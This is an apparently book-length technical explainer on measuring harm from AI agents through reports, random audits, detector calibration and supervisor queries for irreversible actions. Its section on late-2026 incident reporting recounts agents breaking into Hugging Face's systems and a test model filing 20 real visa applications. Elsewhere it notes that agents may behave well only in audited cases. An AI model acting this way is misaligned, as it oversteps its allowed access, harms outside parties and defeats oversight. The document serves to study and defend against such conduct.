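The 3.3% estimate of the harm rate assumes that all 20 reports on the shared drive were true. Suppose instead that one in a thousand harmless deletions also leads to a report, because somebody who mislaid a different file blames the agent. About half of the 20 reports are then false, and with a reporting rate of 6%, the estimated harm rate falls to 1.7%. If two in a thousand harmless deletions lead to a report, the designer would expect about 20 reports even if the agent did no harm. A small rate of false reports matters more when the harm is rarer.

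Dai and colleagues extend their test to allow for this. Let *t* and *f* be the rates at which harmed and unharmed members of a group send reports, each divided by the average reporting rate of the whole population. If *t* is larger than *f* and the group is over-represented by at least β, its harm rate is at least

$$\frac{\beta - f}{t - f}.$$

In their example, β is 1.5, *f* is 1 and *t* is 2, which gives a harm rate of at least 50%. That result depends on *t* being small. When a harm is rare and most reports are true, harmed people report far more than twice as often as the average person. Raising *t* to 20 lowers the bound to 2.6%, and raising *f* to 1.5 lowers it to zero.

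People may also send deliberately false reports. Suppose the true reporting rate is 1%, so that 20 reports imply a harm rate of 20% and the agent should keep deleting. One annoyed employee who sends 20 invented reports raises the estimate to 40% and stops the deletions. Each report counts as 100 harms here, and a lower reporting rate would make each false report raise the estimate even more.

Fake repeat reports have the opposite effect on Liu and colleagues' method. If somebody adds 20 fake repeats to the 20 genuine ones in the earlier example, the estimated reporting rate doubles and the estimated total falls from 51 harmful deletions to 42. Liu and colleagues therefore used anonymised contact details to remove repeats from the same caller. Asking reporters to identify themselves makes this filtering possible, but it may discourage honest reports.

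Training a system to reduce complaints favours harms to people who rarely complain, just as training against a detector favours harms that the detector misses. Suppose 40% of an agent's deletions are harmful, whether the files belong to employees or contractors, but employees report 6% of their losses and contractors report 0.5%. If the agent switches from deleting employees' files to deleting the same number of contractors' files, complaints fall by 92% but the harm stays the same.

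### Victims who cannot know

In the original version of the shared drive, people whose files vanish assume they mislaid them, so nobody reports the loss, however easy the form is to use. A designer can change this by telling people what the agent did. If a weekly message lists each person's deleted files, the share of people who notice a loss and then suspect the agent might rise from 40% to 80%. The reporting rate would then rise from 6% to 12%, and 10,000 deletions would lead to 40 reports instead of 20, even though the harm would be the same.

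Sometimes people know what happened to them but can't tell whether it was wrong. An applicant knows that a bank refused them a loan, but not whether it would have approved a similar applicant from another group. Dai and colleagues' approach can help because applicants report only the refusal, without judging whether it was fair. In the simulation where everyone who was refused a loan sent a report, the test still found groups with a high relative risk.

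This works only when a harm affects some groups more than others. If the bank wrongly refuses the same share of every group, each group sends its expected share of the reports and the test detects nothing. People must also know that a decision took place. If an algorithm doesn't show someone a job advertisement, they won't know there is anything to report, so the designer needs a source of information other than the people affected.

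### Reports about AI systems in late 2026

Most of the legal duties to report harm from AI fall on companies, not on the people affected. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the position in May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents |
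| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Similar to California |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI, and note that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. Dai and colleagues point out that Articles 85 and 87 of the EU Act also provide for reports from individuals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote at the governor's request, recommended a broader system for reporting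 harms that appear once AI products are in use.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

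The number of known incidents can also rise quickly when people start looking, as it did after this one. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A graph by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise, although some of the incidents were older. Matias and Zhang argue that freely available models and the agents built on them also need independent incident reporting.

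In October, the US federal government began to set up a process for AI developers to disclose incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what prompted this. A model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing the process. Federal agencies also published voluntary guidance. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

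Developers can report only what they have noticed. The loss of files on a company's shared drive would almost certainly fall outside all of these rules, and the developer might never hear about it.

#### What incident databases can support

Public databases collect a wider range of harms, mostly from the news. Mengesha and colleagues use the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely on journalists to find and describe incidents, so they contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms.

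Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how often people use AI, how often a use does harm, and how often a harm gets recorded. Suppose recorded incidents double in a year while use triples. Harm per use has fallen by a third if the recording rate stayed constant, but has risen by a third if the recording rate halved.

Their example concerns conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For the United States, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries in 2024, each about one person. In 2025 it had twelve, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the twelve described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The composites probably account for most of the increase, so the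 jump from 2 to at least 10,014 reflects what companies and journalists published more than how chatbots changed.

Verified counts give a lower bound on the number of harms. They can also support a comparison between years if the recording rate was stable and somebody has estimated use separately. Even without a count, a single report can be valuable because it may describe a harm that nobody had listed. The designer of the file-tidying agent would learn from one genuine complaint by a contractor that the loss table needs another column. Drug regulators use reports in much the same way. *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System*, by the Congressional Research Service, explains that VAERS is designed to detect unusual patterns that need investigation, not to determine whether a vaccine caused a problem.

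Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of 100. That is a sensible minimum standard for published statistics, but a decision can require much more precision. The two explanations for the 20 reports on the shared drive differ only by a factor of 12, yet they lead to opposite choices.

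## Random audits, and how they calibrate the other signals

A report arrives only if somebody noticed the harm and blamed the system for it. An *audit* investigates a chosen case and reveals whether harm occurred, even if nobody noticed it or blamed the system. On the shared drive, a colleague could ask everyone with access to a deleted file whether they needed it. Suppose this takes working time worth 0.2. Deleting a file and auditing the deletion is then never the best choice, because deleting without an audit always loses less. But adding this action turns the hopeless game into a hard one, with regret of order *n* to the power 2/3, just as checking did. Unlike a check, an audit finds the harm only after it has happened.

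### When only one decision reveals the truth

Some systems find out whether they were right after only one of their two possible decisions. Users notice spam that a filter lets through, but rarely look at the messages it blocks. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) formalized this problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, and developed it further in *Apple tasting* (2000). Their learner sees each apple's features, such as its variety, then decides whether to taste or discard it, and finds out whether the apple was good only if it tastes it. The learner's goal is to eat good apples, unlike the fruit seller's in the earlier version, so tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes.

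Tasting a bad apple therefore corrects the rule, but a learner that always follows its current rule can go on discarding a good variety forever, because it never tastes the apples it discards. To fix this, the learner can audit its rejections by tasting a random share *q* of the rejected apples.

Suppose that with full feedback, an algorithm would wrongly accept at most *M*₊ apples and wrongly reject at most *M*₋ before it had the right rule. With random tasting, the learner makes about 1/*q* wrong rejections before it discovers one, and over *n* apples it tastes at most about *qn* extra rotten ones. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

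$$M_+ + \frac{M_-}{q} + qn, \qquad \text{which is } M_+ + 2\sqrt{nM_-} \text{ when } q=\sqrt{M_-/n}.$$

If *M*₊ and *M*₋ are both 5 and there are 10,000 apples, the learner should taste about 2.2% of the apples it would otherwise reject. It then makes at most about 452 mistakes, compared with 10 under full feedback.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, which appeared in its final form in 2024, worked out which rates are possible for any class of candidate rules. If one rule in the class is exactly right, the best achievable number of mistakes stays constant, grows as √*n* or grows in proportion to *n*. Under full feedback, the √*n* rate doesn't occur. In November 2026, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, asked what happens when the learner also chooses the order of the apples. Three examples show the differences:

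| Candidate rules | Full feedback | Feedback only on tasted apples | The same, but the learner chooses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any list of 20 rules | constant | constant | constant |
| Exactly one of endlessly many varieties is good | constant | √*n* | √*n* |
| Apples are good above some unknown ripeness | *n* | *n* | constant |

With 20 rules, the learner can taste every apple that at least one surviving rule calls good. Each rotten apple it tastes eliminates a rule, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

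The second example is harder because the learner may meet √*n* varieties, each √*n* times. If it tastes one apple of every variety, it may eat about √*n* rotten ones. If it skips some varieties, it may skip the good one and so discard √*n* good apples.

In the third example, an adversary can keep presenting apples whose ripeness is close to the unknown limit, so even full feedback doesn't help. A learner that chooses the order starts with the ripest apple and works down until it finds a rotten one, which is its only mistake. An auditor with a backlog of cases can sometimes benefit from choosing the order too. Devale and colleagues also found a fourth possible rate, which grows with *n* but no faster than log *n*.

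Even if no rule is exactly right, perhaps because the labels are noisy, the learner can keep its regret to about √*n* for every learnable class. Raman and colleagues proved this for the case where an adversary sets the order, answering a question that Helmbold and colleagues had left open.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) showed that a learner doesn't need randomness if one rule is exactly right, although a deterministic learner does much worse than a random one when labels are noisy. Random audits also have practical advantages. If an auditor checks every hundredth deletion and the agent works through folders of a hundred files, all the audits may fall on the same kind of file. An agent that can predict which cases the auditor will check could also learn to behave well only in those, so the auditor should choose cases after the agent has acted, and the agent should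 have no control over the choice.

### A budget of labels, and when to stop

In other systems, the designer can find out the truth about any case, but can't do so often. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) studied a forecaster that receives the true value only when it requests it. They proved that its average regret can shrink to zero even if the number of requests grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

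Such a small budget makes learning very slow. If the learner has *K* actions and buys *k* labels over *n* rounds, *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) bounds its regret by

$$2\min\left\{n\sqrt{\frac{2\log K}{k}},\; \frac{n^2\log K}{k^2}\right\},$$

as long as *k* isn't too small. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 1,360 with 300 labels and 171 with 900. In this model the answer arrives before the learner acts, so each label also lets it take the best action in that round. An audit reveals the truth only after the action, so a designer who relies on audits can't count on such a low regret.

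On the shared drive, the agent only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 0.3. Near that value, 100 random audits give a 95% margin of error of about 0.09, 400 give 0.045 and 2,000 give 0.02. If 12 of the first 100 audits find harm, the designer can stop and let the agent delete files. If 28 do, the designer may need 2,000 audits or more to tell which side of 0.3 *p* is on, which would add at least 400 to the loss. But if *p* is 0.28, choosing the wrong action loses only 0.02 a round, or 200 over the next 10,000 rounds, so the designer should stop auditing and pick either action.

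A designer who looks at the results after every audit and stops as soon as they seem clear will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The designer can avoid this by deciding in advance when to look, or by using a betting test like the one for reports. It also makes sense to keep doing a few audits after the decision, in case *p* changes.

### Which cases to audit

Suppose an auditor investigates 2,000 deletions chosen at random and records whether the detector flagged each one:

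| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 72 | 168 | 240 |
| Benign | 88 | 1,672 | 1,760 |
| Total | 160 | 1,840 | 2,000 |

The harm rate is 240/2,000 = 12%. An auditor who investigated only the 160 flagged deletions would find 72 harms and miss the other 168. The auditor could correctly conclude that 45% of alarms are true, but would get the same result whether none or all of the unflagged deletions had done harm.

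*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors for psychologically risky behaviour by chatbots. The researchers ran them on conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit, and annotated 100 flagged items by hand. They estimated that 76.3% of the better detector's alarms were correct, with a wide margin of error. They say they can't estimate what share of risky responses that detector missed, or how common such responses are.

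Checking even a few unflagged cases can reveal harms that detectors missed. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) studied users who abuse chatbots. One of the researchers read 29 messages that the detectors had not flagged and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%).

The same audit shows why the order of cases matters. The researcher took the first rows of each file instead of drawing a new random sample. In one file, five of the seven true cases happened to be in the first 22 rows, which gives a rate of 23%, compared with 8.1% for the whole file.

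Audits should also cover cases where the system refused to act. Suppose the agent leaves 1,000 spreadsheets alone because it believes people need half of them. If people need only 10%, leaving each file loses 0.2 more than deleting it, and no audit of deletions will reveal this. The auditor can ask about these files because they still exist, but refused cases are harder to investigate in other systems. A court that detains people it expects to reoffend would have to release some of them to find out whether they would.

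The auditor doesn't have to give every case the same chance of selection, provided that every case has some chance and the auditor records what it was. If case *i* had probability π_i of selection, and *y_i* is 1 when the audit finds harm and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}.$$

For example, suppose the detector flags 800 of 10,000 deletions. The auditor investigates a random 25% of the flagged deletions and finds 90 harms among 200, then investigates a random 5% of the others and finds 42 harms among 460. Each audited deletion represents 4 deletions if it was flagged and 20 if it wasn't, so the estimated harm rate is (360 + 840)/10,000 = 12%. Without these weights, the estimate would be 132/660 = 20%.

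Auditing flagged cases more often doesn't help much here, because the detector misses most harms. With these numbers, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 660 purely random audits. The method helps more when harm is rare and the risk scores are good.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views went to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of being sampled depends on its views and a risk score, and a language model labels the sampled items. Using the score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

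In their simulations, weighting by the score narrowed the 95% interval by 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. Under such extreme weighting, a low-scoring violation is almost never selected, and when it is, it counts for a huge number of items. A much less accurate score hardly biased the estimate but widened the interval by 63%.

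### The rule of three

If the auditor finds no harm in *N* random audits, the designer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 3,000 audits, the limit is about 0.1%. The limit rises to about 4.7/*N* if the auditor finds one harm, and to about 6.3/*N* if the auditor finds two.

Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many audits:

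| Audits without any harm | Upper limit on the harm rate | Harms that could still occur in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

At ten minutes each, 3,000 audits take 500 hours and three million take 500,000 hours. A designer who can't do enough audits to catch a very rare harm needs another kind of evidence.

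The limit also has to be compared with the number of cases in which the failure could occur. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) evaluated a mental-health chatbot on 20,000 real conversations. The worst kind of failure was a conversation about suicide or self-harm in which neither the chatbot nor its safety software gave the user crisis resources. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing what the software had decided. The researchers then used the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, which for 600 cases is 0.5% of all conversations, or 100 of the 20,000. If only 1% of conversations involved suicide or self-harm, that limit would still allow the system to fail in half of them.

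Software can review far more cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured unwanted behaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. At that scale, sampling error is tiny and the reviewer's errors matter more. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of items break a policy, and the automated reviewer catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The measured rate is then 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. Reviewing more items doesn't correct this, so the designer has to measure the reviewer's error rates.

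### Calibrating a detector

The 2,000 audits provide the error rates that the detector's alarms couldn't. The detector flagged 72 of the 240 harmful deletions, so its detection rate *d* is 0.3, and it flagged 88 of the 1,760 benign ones, so its false-alarm rate *f* is 0.05. The standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{240}}\approx 0.03 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{1760}}\approx 0.005.$$

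The detection rate is less certain because it depends only on the harmful cases. If just 0.1% of deletions were harmful, 2,000 audits would find about two harmful cases, and the auditor would need about 240,000 audits to measure the detection rate this precisely.

The designer can now estimate the harm rate among deletions that nobody has audited. If the alarm rate is *a*, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{a-f}{d-f}.$$

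This is the earlier scoring rule for alarms, averaged over all deletions. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers now use it for language models that judge other models' answers.

Suppose the detector later flags 11% of 100,000 new deletions. The estimated harm rate is 0.06/0.25 = 0.24, which is below the threshold at which the agent should leave files alone. Errors in *d* and *f* give this estimate a standard error of about 0.03, so the 95% range runs from about 0.18 to 0.30 and just reaches that threshold. Collecting more alarms would barely narrow the range, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from estimating *d* and *f* with only 2,000 audits.

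A large number of automated judgements can therefore make an estimate look more certain than it is. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an automated judge decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers corrected its results on 65,704 pairs using error rates measured on 164 pairs, where it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. They included the uncertainty from this small sample in their confidence intervals, as a designer should. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the labelling effort between the two kinds of case to make the interval as short as possible.

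### Measuring the reporting rate

The same audits can show how often people report harm. Suppose people had reported 14 of the 240 harmful deletions before the auditor contacted them. The reporting rate is then 14/240 = 5.8%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 9.6%. That rules out a reporting rate as low as 0.5%, which the reports alone could not do.

If another 10,000 deletions lead to 105 true reports, the designer can estimate 105/0.058 ≈ 1,800 harms, or 18% of the deletions. Given the uncertainty in the reporting rate, the harm rate could be from 11% to 30%. The designer should also count how many of the 1,760 benign deletions led to reports, to estimate the rate of false reports.

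The auditor has to look up the reports before asking anybody about the file. Otherwise the question may prompt somebody to send a report, which would make the reporting rate look too high. Auditors should also wait until most harms have had time to surface. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the measured share of views going to violations was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so designers shouldn't assume the two rise and fall together.

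### Combining audits with the other data

The 2,000 audits already give an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, and the designer also has alarms for a much larger number of deletions. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. Let *Z* be 1 if an audited deletion was harmful and 0 otherwise, and let *g* be 1 if the detector flagged a deletion and 0 otherwise. With *L* audited cases and *U* others, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator as

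$$\hat p=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{others}} g\;+\;\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{audited}}\left(Z-\lambda g\right),$$

where λ is a number that sets how much weight the detector gets. The first term uses the alarms to predict the harm rate, and the second uses the audits to correct the prediction. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the detector is badly biased, provided that the auditor chose the cases at random.

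In the example, the audits found a harm rate of 0.12 and an alarm rate of 0.08. Suppose the alarm rate among 100,000 unaudited deletions from the same period is 0.085. Then the audited sample probably contained slightly too few risky files. With the best λ, about 0.36, the estimated harm rate rises to 0.12 + 0.36 × 0.005 ≈ 0.122.

The benefit depends on the detector's quality. A detector with a detection rate of 0.3 makes the 2,000 audits as informative as about 2,200 would be without it, while a rate of 0.9 would make them as informative as about 4,900. Giving the weak detector full weight (λ = 1) would increase the variance by about 20% compared with using the audits alone.

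*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that bad predictions fail to improve precision but don't make the result invalid. It also warns against training the detector on the same cases later used to correct it, because the detector's errors would look too small. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of audits in advance. That number will be too high if the designer ignores the detector and too low if the designer treats its alarms as the truth.

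### Errors by the auditors

All of these calculations treat the auditor's verdict as correct. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) tested this on an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If the two readers' chances of spotting a defect were independent, these figures would suggest a total of about 15 × 9/8 ≈ 17 defective conversations, only one more than they found between them. But both readers may miss the same subtle defects, in which case the true total is higher.

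Auditors also vary in skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on a study of people who review matches proposed by facial-recognition software. People differed widely in their ability to tell faces apart, so some reviewers may be much better than others at judging a match. A designer can test auditors on cases with known answers and give some cases to several auditors. Dobi and colleagues compare their automated labels with the majority verdict of three people. Auditors shouldn't see whether the detector flagged a case, because that could influence their verdict and make the detector look more accurate than it is.

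Using several auditors won't help if none of them can see the harm. Suppose 60 of the unflagged deletions that the auditor recorded as benign actually harmed contractors, whom the auditor never asks. The true harm rate is then 300/2,000 = 15% instead of 12%, and the detector catches 72/300 = 24% of harms instead of 30%. More audits of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, so the designer would have to change how auditors investigate, for example by having them contact people outside the company.

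Even an imperfect audit can find many defects that an automated one misses. Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent had an automated gate meant to catch failures during testing. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but a person who read them all found 23 distinct defects. The rule of three puts the gate's detection rate for such defects below about 13%. No formula could have corrected the gate's results, because with no alarms the estimated defect rate is zero or less.

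The language model that scored the conversations had flagged many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, its notes mentioned suspected bugs in 125 of them. But the gate never used the model's notes or scores, and reacted only when the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. Using the notes in the gate might catch many defects without a better model. The test conversations were simulated and included many difficult situations, so the 23 defects don't show how often real customers had problems.

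### When a calibration expires

A detector's error rates apply only to the kind of behaviour the auditor measured them on. Training can change that behaviour, as it did in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. The rates can also change when the designer updates the detector, new users arrive or people start storing different files.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that Rogan and Gladen's correction can use a judge's error rates on one model to evaluate another only if those rates are the same for both. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 labelled cases per system were too few for precise corrected results. It adds that a larger sample would make the results more precise, but the correction would still assume that the labelled cases resemble the rest.

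Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption if the designer audits a random sample of the deletions whose harm rate they want to know. If the detector gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but stays right on average. However, the designer has to run new audits in every period.

It takes less work to keep the old calibration and continue auditing at a low rate to see whether it still holds, but this can be slow. Suppose the detection rate halves from 0.3 to 0.15 while 12% of deletions remain harmful. The designer needs about 64 harmful cases to have an 80% chance of noticing the change, which takes about 530 audits, or more than ten weeks at 50 audits a week. During that time, the designer would underestimate the harm by more than half. After a major update, it is therefore safer to run a new batch of audits immediately than to wait for the routine ones to reveal a problem.

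## Asking a supervisor when a mistake cannot be undone

If a harm cannot be undone, an audit can protect only later files. Suppose the company publishes every file that the agent leaves on the shared drive. Deleting a file may destroy something irreplaceable, while leaving it may expose a secret that puts somebody in danger. The agent's feedback shows neither mistake, and nobody can reverse either one. But the agent can ask the company's records manager what to do with a file before it acts.

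Researchers who study this problem use *catastrophe* for any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. Some call the supervisor a mentor or an advisor.

### Why low regret is not enough

A learner with low regret can make any number of mistakes as long as they become rare enough, so low regret is much too weak a standard when a single mistake can be fatal. The table assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same in every round and depends on the planned number of rounds *n*.

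| Chance of catastrophe per round | Value for 10,000 rounds | Chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 10,000 | As *n* grows, that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√*n* | 1% | practically zero | falls to 0 |
| 1/*n* | 0.01% | 37% | stays at 37% |
| 1/*n* to the power 4/3 | 0.0005% | 95% | rises to 100% |

The average loss approaches zero in every row. An agent in the top row has the same regret as a good learner in an easy game, yet it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Assigning a huge loss to catastrophe doesn't help, because the regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss.

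Ordinary learning also relies on trying things out. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a *trap*. One action earns a reward of 1 in every round, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A learner that doesn't know which is which can find out only by acting, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Kosoy points out that much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by treating a trap the learner has already entered as given. Algorithms designed under these assumptions explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

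*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to perform well in the long run. According to a post introducing the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the exploration needed for that guarantee is enough to kill the agent in any environment that is even minimally difficult and dangerous. The post recommends leaving exploration to a person or another trusted party.

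Developers can also instruct a model to be careful. Under a model specification reproduced in *SIGMA* (2026), a language model should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance when the consequences may be irreversible. But a model can follow that rule only if it can recognize dangerous actions, and it can't learn to do that from feedback that never shows the harm.

### A learner judged by its chance of avoiding catastrophe

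*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) gives the agent a supervisor. In each round *t*, the agent sees an input *x_t*, such as a description of a file, and either chooses an action *y_t* or asks the supervisor. If it asks, the supervisor names an action and the agent carries it out. Each action has a payoff μ_t(*x_t*, *y_t*), which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of the payoffs of the actions taken.

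The agent's regret compares its product with the supervisor's. If π(*x*) is what the supervisor would do with input *x*, then

$$R = \log \prod_{t=1}^{n} \mu_t(x_t, \pi(x_t)) \;-\; \log \prod_{t=1}^{n} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

A regret of 0.01 means the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99% of the supervisor's, and a regret of 0.5 means it is about 60%. The aim is for *total* regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as *n* grows.

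The agent never sees a payoff. At best, people observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, and when the harm is silent, the agent doesn't observe even that. It can learn only by asking the supervisor, and the answer tells it what the supervisor would do but not what the loss would be. An agent that always asked would have zero regret, so the model also requires the number of questions to grow more slowly than *n*.

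To need fewer questions, the agent has to apply old answers to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that an action the supervisor chose in one case is nearly as safe as the supervisor's own choice in a similar case. For any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))\big| \;\leq\; L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where the right-hand side is the distance between the inputs multiplied by a constant *L*. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, then it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place.

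### Why this is still not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, worst-case regret grows without limit whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than *n*. This holds even if the supervisor never causes a catastrophe, in which case the agent's chance of causing one approaches 100%.

Their proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and divides that range into many strips of equal width. In each strip, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is dangerous. The safe action varies independently from strip to strip, so an answer about one strip gives the agent no information about any other. On the shared drive, this would happen if no rule connected the records manager's decisions about different projects.

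Local generalisation limits how dangerous the wrong action can be. It is safe at the edges of a strip and most dangerous in the middle, so narrower strips contain less danger. But if there are too few strips, the agent can afford to ask about all of them. Plaut and colleagues therefore set the number of strips to √(*qn*), where *q* is the number of questions. Most strips then never get a question, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of the rounds. With *s* strips, a wrong guess has an average chance of catastrophe of *L*/(4*s*), so the regret is about

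$$\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{4s} \;=\; \frac{L}{8}\sqrt{\frac{n}{q}}.$$

For a million rounds and *L* = 1, this gives:

| Questions | Strips | Regret | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 12.5 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 1,000 | about 32,000 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

These figures slightly overstate the danger, because they ignore the strips where the agent has asked. The result also requires that neither action is safe everywhere. If one were, the agent could always take it without asking, an option that the next section discusses.

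### A limited class of policies

The strips are hard because the supervisor's decisions follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the supervisor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. One such class is all policies of the form "delete files older than some age", where the agent doesn't know which age the supervisor uses.

They measure richness by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the class contains every possible combination of decisions. The age rule has a VC dimension of 1, because it can't delete a newer file and keep an older one. For the strips, the VC dimension equals the number of strips, so it grows without limit as *n* grows.

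A finite VC dimension is enough if no region of inputs is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner under full feedback. The age rule fails this stricter test for the same reason the ripe-apple rule does.

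Before it starts, the agent makes a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each policy the same weight. In each round, it then does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the records manager about the file. Policies that would have decided differently lose weight.
2. If it didn't ask, it draws a policy from the list, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and looks up what that policy would do.
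3. It searches its record of earlier unfamiliar files for the most similar one where the manager chose the same action. If that file is close enough, the agent takes the action.
4. Otherwise it asks the manager, follows the answer and adds the file to its record.

The random questions make mistakes rare, because policies that disagree with the manager soon carry little weight. The familiarity test makes each mistake less dangerous. If the agent deletes a file that the manager would have left, it must have a record of the manager deleting a very similar file. By local generalisation, the deletion is then almost as safe as leaving the file. This is why the agent searches only for files where the manager chose the action the agent is about to take.

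With *k* input dimensions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is of order *n* to the power −1/(2*k* + 1), and the number of questions is of order *n* to the power (4*k* + 1)/(4*k* + 2). For a million rounds:

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds with a random question | 10% | 72% |
| Questions | about 100,000 | about 720,000 |
| Distance at which a file counts as familiar | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
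| Mistakes | about 100 | about 2 |
| Regret | about 0.01 | about 0.5 |

The regret is the number of mistakes multiplied by the danger of each. In one dimension, there are about 100 mistakes, and each raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.0001. If the input is the file's age, scaled so that 1 means ten years, two files count as similar only if their ages differ by less than nine hours.

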